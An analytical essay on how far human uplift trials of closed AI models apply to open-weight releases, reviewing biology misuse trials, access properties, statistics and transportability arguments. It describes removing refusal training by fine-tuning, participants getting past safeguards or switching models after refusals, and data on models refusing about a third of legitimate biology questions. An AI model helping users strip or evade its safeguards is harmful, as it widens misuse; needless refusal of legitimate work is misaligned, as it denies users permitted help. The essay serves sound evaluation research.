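# How far misuse uplift studies of API models apply to open-weight releases

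## What an uplift study measures and what open weights change

An uplift study measures how much an AI model helps people carry out a task. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare what the two groups achieve. The difference between the groups is the uplift. Researchers have used this method to study programming, legal work and medicine. AI developers and governments also use it to assess the risk of misuse, for instance whether a chatbot would enable an untrained person to do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon.

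In almost all of the misuse studies, participants used a closed model, available only through the developer's chat product or programming interface (API). Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that turn an input into an answer. Anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter such an open-weight model. Companies and governments judging an open-weight release therefore have to rely mostly on studies of people using closed models.

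There is rarely time to run a new human trial before a model's weights are released. The Chinese company Moonshot AI put its model Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Before the weights came out, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They tested the model's own skill at cyberattacks and ran no human trial, which would have taken too long. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the usual gap between the end of training and release at days or a few weeks, while the largest laboratory trial so far took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Whoever assesses the next open-weight release will therefore probably rely on an older result from someone else's study.

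### How an uplift trial works

The best account of how researchers run these studies is *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running them. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised controlled trials. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

An uplift study begins with recruitment. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use stand-ins such as students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. Studies of novices exclude people with experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), for example, excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice.

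Researchers then randomly assign each participant to the treatment arm, which gets the model, or the control arm, which does not. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled might pick the model, and their advantage would look like the model's effect. With random assignment, the two arms differ at the start only by chance.

The control arm usually has internet access, but keeping AI out of it is now difficult because search engines show AI answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, mentions controls restricted to "2023 level online resources" and warns that AI-written text has already changed the web those participants see. Other studies have given the control arm access to human experts or older software. The choice matters because uplift is measured relative to the control arm. A release decision often depends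 on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and sources already allow. A control arm with search alone leaves out existing models, so the study measures something somewhat different from marginal risk.

Both arms get the same task, and researchers should set the pass mark in advance. Participants do some tasks on a computer (in silico) and others by hand in a laboratory (wet-lab). For safety and practical reasons, researchers study a harmless stand-in for one route to harm. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on other routes.

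In blinded scoring, the judges do not know which arm of the study a sample or answer came from, so their expectations cannot bias the scores. Participants can seldom be blinded, because people know when they are using a chatbot. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from what participants expect of AI rather than from what the model can do.

The treatment arm receives a model with a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set it up), safety filters and tools, and the developer can change any of these during the study. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that the same model had begun to refuse far more requests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration. Publishing the weights changes the configuration, which makes it harder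 to apply results from an API study to an open-weight release.

### Three ways to state the result

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK institute ties it to harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. Here it always means a comparison of people with and without a model, and there are three common ways to measure it.

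In a hypothetical trial, the task completion rate is 5% in the control arm (p₀) and 17% in the treatment arm (p₁).

- The difference in success rates is p₁ − p₀ = 17% − 5% = 12 percentage points. Of every hundred people given the model, twelve succeed who would otherwise have failed, on average.
- The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀ = 0.17 / 0.05 = 3.4. A person with the model is 3.4 times as likely to succeed. ("Risk" is the medical statistician's word for the probability of any outcome, including a good one.)
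- The odds ratio compares odds, meaning successes per failure. The odds are 17 to 83 with the model, or about 0.205, and 5 to 95 without it, or about 0.053. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.9.

Researchers report odds ratios largely because the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes produces them. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two differ more as success becomes common, and a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for the risk ratio will overstate the effect. For example, if the control group succeeds 50% of the time, an odds ratio of 3.9 means a rise to about 80%, which is a risk ratio of only 1.6.

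The choice of measure also matters when applying a result elsewhere. Suppose only 1% of a second group would succeed without AI. If the difference of 12 points carries over, 13% will succeed with the model. If the risk ratio carries over, 3.4% will, and if the odds ratio does, about 3.8% will. The first forecast is nearly four times the second, and the invented trial gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

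### What the form of access lets a user change

Access modality is how a user reaches a model and what that form of access lets them change. The literature usually treats it as a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed through hosted and API access to downloadable and fully open, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. A scale is better than a binary, but it still suggests that all restrictions loosen together as a model becomes more open. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an uplift study needs by naming five separate properties of open-weight models: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run locally, no way to rescind access and weak monitoring. Slightly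 finer distinctions help when studying misuse.

| Property | Under API access | Under open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer sets it and can strengthen it later | The developer sets it once; the user can then alter it |
| Safety classifiers | The developer runs them | Whoever runs the model decides whether to have any |
| Logging and bans | The developer can read traffic and close accounts | The developer sees nothing by default |
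| Fine-tuning | The developer decides who may do it, and how | The user decides |
| Tools and scaffolding | The user can add many, within the developer's limits | The user decides |
| Cost of running | The developer owns the hardware and charges for use | The user buys or rents the hardware |
| Withdrawal | The developer can change or retire the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

Refusal training and safety classifiers can both block a request, but only refusal training is part of the model's weights. It is further training that makes the model itself decline dangerous requests, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. A safety classifier is a separate filter that checks requests or answers, and it stays on the developer's servers unless the developer publishes it too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, judge that refusals are much easier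 to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, though they expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive. Not everyone who wants to remove refusals intends harm. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, describes users who want to avoid refusals because they object to a company deciding what they may ask.

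Developers cannot log how people use an open-weight model on their own machines at home. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers do not see how people use it on rented cloud servers either.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a user's own data. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. API access and open weights differ less in scaffolding than in other respects, because anyone who can call a closed model from code can build a program around it. However, an API user cannot stop the developer's classifiers from scanning the traffic.

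Cost is the property on which downloaders are worse off than API users. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access because publishing a component makes it available, but people still need computing infrastructure to use it. A small open-weight model that runs on a laptop and a very large one that needs a rack of servers are equally open, legally and technically, but far fewer people can use the large one in practice.

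When a provider withdraws an API model, studies of it become harder to repeat. OpenAI lists o3, one of the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, for shutdown on December 11, 2026, after which no one will be able to repeat that part of the study through the standard API. UK AISI notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open-weight models give people a base that providers cannot change or deprecate. That permanence worries regulators, but it would also make a trial of such a model easier to replicate.

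### Cases in between

Several common arrangements take some properties from one column of the table and some from the other.

The first is fine-tuning through an API. The user supplies training data and gets access to the changed model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can screen the data, keep its classifiers running and read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues describe such services as more restrictive and costly than working on open weights, but note that users have also weakened the safety training of closed models this way. The developer can also stop offering fine-tuning without changing its other services. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

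Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own machines and sell access, so users don't need their own hardware. The host knows which model each customer is using and could log or filter requests and ban customers, perhaps in coordination with the developer. But a customer whom one host turns away can go to another, or download the weights. The label "open-weight" also doesn't specify how people access a model. Until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, everybody who used the model had only API access. Now some people use it through Moonshot's API while others run their own copies. A researcher could run an uplift trial on Kimi K3 through that API and correctly call it a study of an open-weight model, but the trial wouldn't show what people do when they can alter the model.

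Developers also lend researchers a helpful-only model, which they have trained or altered so that it does not refuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this separately from switching off the classifiers and from permission to fine-tune. An ordinary model with its classifiers off still has its refusal training. A researcher with a helpful-only model faces about as few refusals as an open-weight user who has removed the safety training, but, like other API users, may have no right to train the model further and can lose access if the developer withdraws it.

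API and open-weight access therefore differ in several ways at once. If volunteers with a downloaded model outperformed volunteers with a chat product in a trial, the cause could be missing refusals, missing classifiers, fine-tuning or better tools, and the trial could not tell these apart. A tie would also be hard to interpret, because fewer refusals might have raised the success rate while slower hardware lowered it. Official comparisons already have to choose which properties to hold equal. TechInformed reports that when the two institutes compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. That is a fair way to compare what the models can do, but it does not show what a member of the public could have got from each of them in July.

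Some of the properties would hardly affect a trial's results. Volunteers in an approved study have no reason to fear logs or a ban, so removing them should hardly change how many volunteers succeed. A real attacker's decision to use the model at all might depend on them. Similarly, whether a model can be withdrawn affects how long people can use it but has little effect on the success rate within an eight-week study.

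## What access participants had in the published trials

Few researchers have published trials in which people attempt weapons-related biology, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without a language model. Participants' access varied widely between these trials. In some, they used ordinary models with the safeguards on. In the largest laboratory trial, they used closed models with the safety classifiers off, and in one early exercise, they used an open-weight model without its refusals. Readers need to know which of these conditions produced a result before they apply it to an open-weight release.

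### Attack planning in 2023

In the summer of 2023, RAND researchers tested whether a chatbot would help people plan a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three played malicious actors in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B. RAND has not named the models. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work at most 80 hours. RAND aimed to give each team someone with biology experience and someone used to language models.

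Both models had their refusals on, and every team received a short guide to AI assistants that included advice on getting past them. Even so, LLM A declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. One team called the model "hard to even use as a research assistant". LLM B answered more readily. One team said it could "easily get around its safeguards", while others lost time repeating their attempts and checking the answers.

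Four experts then scored the written plans for biological feasibility and four others scored them for operational feasibility, both on a nine-point scale. They scored alone, met to discuss their disagreements, and scored again. RAND calculated a plan's viability as the geometric mean of its two average scores (the square root of their product), so that a plan that scored very low on either measure could not score well overall. For example, one team with LLM A got 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, which gave a viability of √(1.25 × 4.5) = 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

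Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale. With only four teams in the control arm and eight in the treatment arm, the exercise had little power to detect a difference. Mouton and colleagues thought who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

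A null result from models that refuse could mean, among other things, that the models didn't know enough to help or that they knew enough and declined. RAND tested this to a limited extent by adding a team skilled at getting past refusals. That team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of the 15 RAND collected. Judging by the chat logs, though, the score seems to have come from the team's careful reading of published research and not from the model. Only four experts scored the plan, and they skipped the discussion round, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. This single team's result weakly suggests that in 2023 the models were limited more by their knowledge than by their refusals. The models are now more than three years old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

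For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues held a hackathon in which participants could use a model with its refusals removed. There were 17 participants, according to The Decoder's *Open-source language models could simplify bioterrorism, study finds*. They played bioterrorists trying to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, and typed openly malicious requests into two copies of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, side by side. One copy was Meta's own version, and the other, which the organisers called "Spicy", had been fine-tuned to remove the refusals. Gopal and colleagues reported that Spicy helped participants devise plans for obtaining the virus. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the means to acquire pandemic agents "no matter how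 robustly safeguarded" those models were.

The hackathon had no control group working with the internet alone, and critics objected that this makes the uplift impossible to measure. If the participants would have found the same material with a search engine, the uplift was zero. Defenders of the study conceded that it should at least have proposed a follow-up with a control group, but they argued that governments have to act under uncertainty and that a flawed study could justify temporary restrictions while researchers prepared better studies. They also argued that a model can add danger even when the information is available elsewhere, because small inconveniences deter people.

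The critics and defenders disagree partly about the word "evidence". The critics meant reasonably strong evidence, while the defenders meant anything that is more likely to happen if a claim is true than if it is false. Even by the defenders' definition, the hackathon provides little evidence about uplift, because an altered model would be about as likely to answer the participants whether or not a search engine would have served them equally well. It is much better evidence that a fine-tuned copy will answer the kinds of requests that the developer trained the original to refuse. The point about inconvenience is reasonable, but it is a prediction that people with search alone would do worse or give up, and only a control arm could test it.

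### Novices in the laboratory

A written plan doesn't show that anyone could carry it out. In two later trials, novices worked in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that require some of the same skills.

The smaller trial was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience in biology and randomly assigned five to each arm. Both arms had internet access. The treatment arm also had OpenAI's reasoning model o1 through a text terminal, and the researchers encouraged participants in that arm to use its "deep research" mode. Participants had to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, a task that took about three days.

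Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Everyone who failed could try again, and one more person in each arm then succeeded. The totals should therefore be four of five with o1 and two of five without it, although Romero-Severson and colleagues give the control total as three. Experts helped anyone in either arm who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done alone. The researchers say the study was too small for a statistically significant result, and treat it as a trial run for larger ones.

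Their methods section does not mention safeguards. Safeguards probably didn't matter, since a classroom-level task with a harmless protein gives them little to block. The choice of product seems to have mattered more. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech as well as text. Its instructions kept referring to a nonexistent red button on laboratory machines, and volunteers found the interface distracting. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1.

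The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were novices, most of them undergraduates, who came for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a measurement task. Participants received an objective and a stocked laboratory but no protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

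The control arm could use search engines, databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post. Firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search results. The treatment arm had the same resources plus current models from Anthropic (the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series), Google (the Gemini 2.5 series) and OpenAI (several models, including o3 and GPT-4.5). It gained GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, when their developers released them. Treatment participants could switch between models or use several at once, and could upload photographs of their work. All participants had four hours of training in how to use language models before random assignment.

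All the models ran without safety classifiers, but Hong and colleagues' description of the intervention does not mention removing the refusal training. Participants therefore had more freedom than an ordinary customer but less than someone who downloads an open-weight model. Only the developers can grant this kind of access to a closed model, so repeating the trial requires their cooperation.

Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have greatly lowered the completion rate or substantially raised it. Completion rates were far below what the researchers had planned for, which greatly reduced the trial's statistical power.

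Participants with models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports success rates of 69% with models and 55% without for cell culture, 18% and 12% for virus production, 10% and 7% for the measurement task, and 16% and 18% for DNA assembly. None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%). In the full group, people with models finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, a larger share of participants with models completed the step.

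After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and all participants. It estimates a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind. On the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, and a ratio above about 2.6 is unlikely.

Removing refusal training as well would probably not have changed the result much. The individual tasks are ordinary molecular biology, and Hong and colleagues describe difficulties other than refusals: the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, some participants hardly used them, 40% never uploaded a picture, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Copies of the same models without refusal training would have had the same gaps in knowledge, unless someone had also trained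 them to be better at the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their numbers as a worst-case estimate, partly because they did not test models with extra tools built on top.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect with the safeguards on. The 57 participants answered questions and wrote code on a computer for eight sets of tasks, with time limits from 1.5 to 13 hours. They did no laboratory work.

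Six of the eight question sets depend on ten people without a science background, whose degrees were in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered a large number of questions, mostly multiple-choice or short-answer. Each person alternated between having the models and not having them, and so served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, did the other two sets, which involved coding and longer design problems. Most of them did a single task, either with or without the models.

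When participants had model access, they used a tool that connected them to o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and various other models, with Claude Opus 4 added halfway through. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports. Without model access, they had ordinary web search and had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

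Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract describes the novices as "4.16× more accurate", but this treats the odds ratio as a risk ratio. The risk ratio is about 3.4, as in the invented trial in the previous section, which is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. On a similar test about human pathogens, it rose from 0.104 to 0.413. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher still.

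The exception was Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design problem, where people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so participants no longer had to search for the information they needed. The instructions for the human participants also left out a required section, so the graders had to drop three of ten criteria from the last part.

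### Did safeguards get in the way?

The study's most important figure for open weights is that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, according to the abstract. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques hardly hinder dangerous use. If they are right, removing the safeguards would add little, and results from API studies would carry over to open weights more easily. But the figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, for several reasons.

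After each task, participants wrote a paragraph of free reflection, and a language model then labelled these notes with codes. One code, "jailbreak difficulty", was for people who described struggling with refusals or filters, and it applied to 10.4% of the treatment group. The other 89.6% includes anyone who never met a refusal and anyone who met one but didn't write about it. The list of suggested topics didn't ask about refusals directly, but it did ask for occasions when the model was "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating". Participants could naturally have complained about refusals there, so the lack of complaints is some evidence that they had little difficulty, though weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would be.

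There may also be problems with how the study counted its results. The published percentages for the treatment group all fit a denominator of 77 (10.4%, for example, is 8 out of 77), but the study had only 57 participants across both conditions. The unit may therefore be something other than a person, perhaps a person on a particular set of tasks. A separate measure labelled "LLM refusal" was 24.7% in the treatment group and 22.1% in the control group. The control group had no language model that could refuse them, so the measure doesn't mainly reflect refusals, and the published codebook does not define it.

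A safeguard only hinders participants who request something it would block, and much of the task material was ordinary biology. One set covers basic laboratory techniques. LAB-Bench tests routine research skills such as reading figures and looking things up in databases, and Humanity's Last Exam is a general academic test. One of the sample notes is about how parasites spread, and another is about a medication that regulates pressure. A participant could work through many of these questions without triggering a refusal. The virology and pathogen tests are more sensitive because they cover practical work on viruses, but even their questions are phrased as requests for help with an experiment, with no stated wish to do harm. The participants in the 2023 hackathon, by contrast, openly stated their pretended intentions.

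At least one set triggered the safeguards. When Zhang and colleagues gave Long-Form Virology to four models without a human, two refused most or all of the prompts. They add that refusals were not unique to this set, but it is the only one on which access to models gave no benefit. The paper that participants received may well explain the lack of benefit, as the researchers think. Refusals could also have contributed, and the published results don't separate the two effects.

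Participants could also use more than one model in the same tool, which a trial of a single product would not allow. If one model refused a question, they could ask another, so the safeguards were only as strong as those of the most permissive model available. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, too.

The participants' notes show only that safeguards seldom bothered people enough for them to mention it, when they had several models to choose from in mid-2025 and most of their tasks were not the kind safeguards are meant to stop. The tool logged every query except those to Deep Research. A count of refusals in these logs by task and model would be far more informative than the notes.

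### What "API study" covers

| Trial | Models | Safeguards | Participants and task | With model against without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from 2023, in a custom chat interface | Refusals on | 12 teams of three; plan an attack | Viability 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9 |
| Gopal and colleagues | Llama-2-70B, original and altered | Refusals on in one copy, off in the other | 17 people; find a way to obtain a virus | No control arm |
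| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1 with deep research | Not described in the methods | 10 novices; a three-day laboratory task | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at the first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues | Closed models from three companies, with image upload | Classifiers off | 153 novices; eight weeks of laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Closed models from the same companies, and others, with Deep Research | On | 57 novices; eight sets of computer tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 |

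Participants in every trial here except the hackathon used models through an interface that somebody else controlled. People usually group these trials as API studies, but that label leaves out important differences in the safeguards participants faced. RAND's teams struggled with refusals, Hong and colleagues' participants faced no classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues' participants could switch between different companies' safeguards within the same window.

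The trial with classifiers off found no significant difference in its main result, while a trial with safeguards on found a large one. One trial tested laboratory work and the other tested answers on a screen, and this difference in tasks is a much more likely explanation than safeguards helping novices. Comparing results across trials therefore can't show what effect safeguards have. To measure that effect, a single trial would have to vary the safeguards and hold the rest constant.

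Meta has come closest to a controlled trial of open weights. Its technical report on the Llama 3 models (2024) describes a six-hour exercise in which teams of two drew up fictitious plans for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Expert graders found no significant uplift. Meta also had 62 internal volunteers attempt hacking challenges with and without the model, and again found no significant gain. Although the model was open-weight, Meta set it up and chose the tools, so participants were in much the same position as API users. Neither trial compared the model with an altered copy.

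None of these trials compared people using a closed model through an API with people using an altered open-weight model, and there appears to be no published controlled trial that does. The 2023 hackathon used an altered model but had no control arm, and the trials that did have one didn't test an altered model. Any claim about how much more an altered model would help a novice than a closed one is therefore an inference from other kinds of evidence.

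### What a trial report should record

Much of the uncertainty above comes from missing description, and supplying it would take less work than running another trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, whose developers consulted 23 experts, already lists the most important details to report. Under its heading on elicitation, a report should give the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during the test, any adaptations the testers made because of them, and the techniques they used to get the best out of the model. One reason for including mitigations is that testing only the safeguarded version can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody gets past the safeguards. For open weights, another reason is that the decision to release is often irreversible.

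The standard is mainly for benchmarks, which have no human participants, and offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix, but the same items work for both. RAND's report falls short on model version because it names neither model. Hong and colleagues list the models and the dates new ones arrived, and say that the classifiers were off, but readers still have to guess about refusal training. Developers' own trials can be harder to judge. Anthropic has run small trials with novices on its Claude models, and according to Zhang and colleagues the results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Anthropic's Claude 4 trial as a source of valuable information that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine the method.

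A list of active safeguards doesn't show which of them had an effect. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (July 2026), Mahato proposed that evaluators record what happens to a request at each stage before the user sees a response. In the setup Mahato studied, a request goes first to the provider's model, which may refuse. If the model answers, a separate control checks the draft and can pass it, add a warning, cut parts of it or block it. Most evaluations record only what the user finally sees, so evaluators may credit the later control with stopping a request the model had already refused.

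The bookkeeping is simple. Let P be 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the later control intervenes on a request that reaches it. The overall outcome is then

I = P + (1 − P) × D

so that I is 1 whenever either of them steps in. Suppose a provider refuses 33 out of 100 harmless questions and the later control blocks 10 of the other 67. The user loses 43 answers, and 33 of those losses are the provider's doing. It also follows that no adjustment to the later control can bring the total below 33.

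On a set of legitimate biology questions, Mahato found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. In a later test, two of six combinations of a model and a control met a preset standard for blocking risky requests more often than harmless ones. Both used the same Claude Opus model, which on its own refused risky requests 55.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. One control left this gap unchanged and the other reduced it by 4.3 points, so anyone looking only at the final outcome would have wrongly credited the controls.

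Mahato worked with benchmarks and had no human participants, and uses "uplift" for a change in benchmark scores and blocking rates, which is not the sense it has here. The method would nevertheless suit a human trial. The refusal rates alone show why it's needed: two trials with "safeguards on" could differ by a third of all legitimate questions, depending only on which company's model the researchers chose. For each request, a trial could log

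- which model and version received it, and whether anyone had altered the weights
- whether the model itself declined, or a classifier stopped the request or the answer
- what the participant did next, such as rephrasing the question, trying another model, going back to a search engine or giving up.

RAND kept its chat logs, so it could have counted how often LLM A refused users' requests and how often it gave useless answers. The logs can't show what an unrestricted version would have told those users. To find that out, researchers could put the refused requests to a helpful-only version after the trial and have experts grade the replies.

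Readers could also use full logs from a trial like this to learn what works against each safeguard. Under the *STREAM (ChemBio)* procedure for sensitive details, the developer leaves them out of the public report, gives them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body alongside the results.

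## The argument for carrying a result over to open weights

External validity is whether a finding holds outside the study that produced it. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025), a review for epidemiologists, gives the example of a trial of aspirin and heart disease among male American physicians. The trial's investigators wondered whether aspirin would also help physicians who had stayed out of the trial, and men who were not physicians. The review calls the first question one of generalizability, because the participants came from that same group of physicians, and the second one of transportability, because men who were not physicians could not have entered the trial. Applying an API trial to an open-weight release is a transportability problem, since no participant could have used an altered copy of the released model.

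Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe transportability as a licence to carry a causal effect from an experiment to a population that researchers can only observe. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", usually listing what might go wrong but rarely stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Uplift research has similar lists of threats. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a difference in "access modality" between the system in the study and the system in use. That warning is correct, but readers also need the assumptions written down to know when an API result would apply to open weights.

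### The reassuring argument

Suppose a trial of API models finds no significant uplift, as Hong and colleagues' trial did for its main laboratory outcome, and a developer then wants to publish the weights of a different model. The argument that the release is safe goes as follows.

1. The released model is no more capable than the models in the trial.
2. Participants met no more refusals than users of an altered copy of the released model would.
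3. Further training cannot lift the released model above the tested ones.
4. Its users will have no better tools than the participants had.
5. Its users will be no more skilled than the participants were.
6. The trial could have detected an effect large enough to matter.

Therefore the release adds little to what people can already do.

Each premise rules out one way the released model could help people more than the trial showed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models often got DNA sequences wrong. A more capable model might get them right, and so might a weaker one after further training on specialist material. In either case, the trial would have measured a limitation that the released model doesn't have.

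An altered copy refuses almost nothing, so Premise 2 holds only if the study's participants also met almost no refusals. Switching off the classifiers, as Hong and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee this, because the model itself can still refuse.

Users with better tools or more skill could get more out of the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices may not notice the error. A model that doesn't help a novice could therefore still help someone with some training.

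Premise 6 concerns only the trial, so if it fails, it fails for every release that someone might use that trial to justify. A trial can miss even a large effect if few people succeed in either arm, as happened in Hong and colleagues' trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that reports state clearly what an uplift experiment has the power to detect.

If a premise is false, the trial no longer gives a reason to think the release is safe, and the developer needs another reason. A false premise doesn't show that the release is dangerous.

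Premises 3, 4 and 5 also have to stay true for as long as copies of the model exist. Training methods and tools improve, and people get better at using models. An argument that was sound at release could therefore become unsound a year later, and nobody can recall the copies.

Even if all six premises hold, the conclusion covers only the success rate of each person who tries. The number of successes also depends on how many people try. If a release without logs or bans doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would double even if uplift stayed the same.

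### The mirror argument

A trial that finds uplift supports an argument in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' accuracy on computer tasks by about 12 percentage points with safeguards on. An altered open-weight model would have no safeguards to get past, so it should help at least as much. This argument needs premises of its own:

1. The released model is at least as capable as the models in the trial.
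2. Removing the refusals does not damage its abilities.
3. People can actually run it, on their own hardware or somebody else's, at a usable speed.

The list is shorter because the argument is only meant to establish a minimum. Extra training or better tools would raise the uplift further, so they don't have to be ruled out. The argument also doesn't depend on whether the trial had enough power to find an effect, since it found one, although *Principles and Guidelines* warns that small studies tend to overstate the effects they detect.

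The argument also needs a fourth premise, that users of the released model have at least roughly the tools and skills that participants had. Someone with a single downloaded model and no search tool has less than Zhang and colleagues gave participants, even if that model is as good as any one model in the study.

The argument also assumes that an answer never leaves a user worse off than a refusal would. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They think plausible wrong answers often deter people more than refusals do, because a determined user will recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but may trust a wrong answer and waste time on it. If an altered model answers everything but is often wrong about the most difficult material, some of its users might have done better with a refusal and a search engine. This would matter most for a weak model, and it seems unlikely to cancel an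 effect of 12 percentage points for a model as capable as those in the trial.

The reassuring argument is meant to set a maximum on uplift and the mirror argument a minimum, so a person can accept both if they concern different tasks. For example, models might help novices a great deal with questions on a screen and very little at a laboratory bench. Neither argument justifies inferring uplift at the bench from uplift on screen, because both keep the task fixed and change only the form of access and what comes with it.

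### What can be adjusted and what cannot

When only the people differ between a trial and the place where somebody wants to use its result, the adjustment is simple. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, one can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers:

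effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in the trial × share of New Yorkers of that age)

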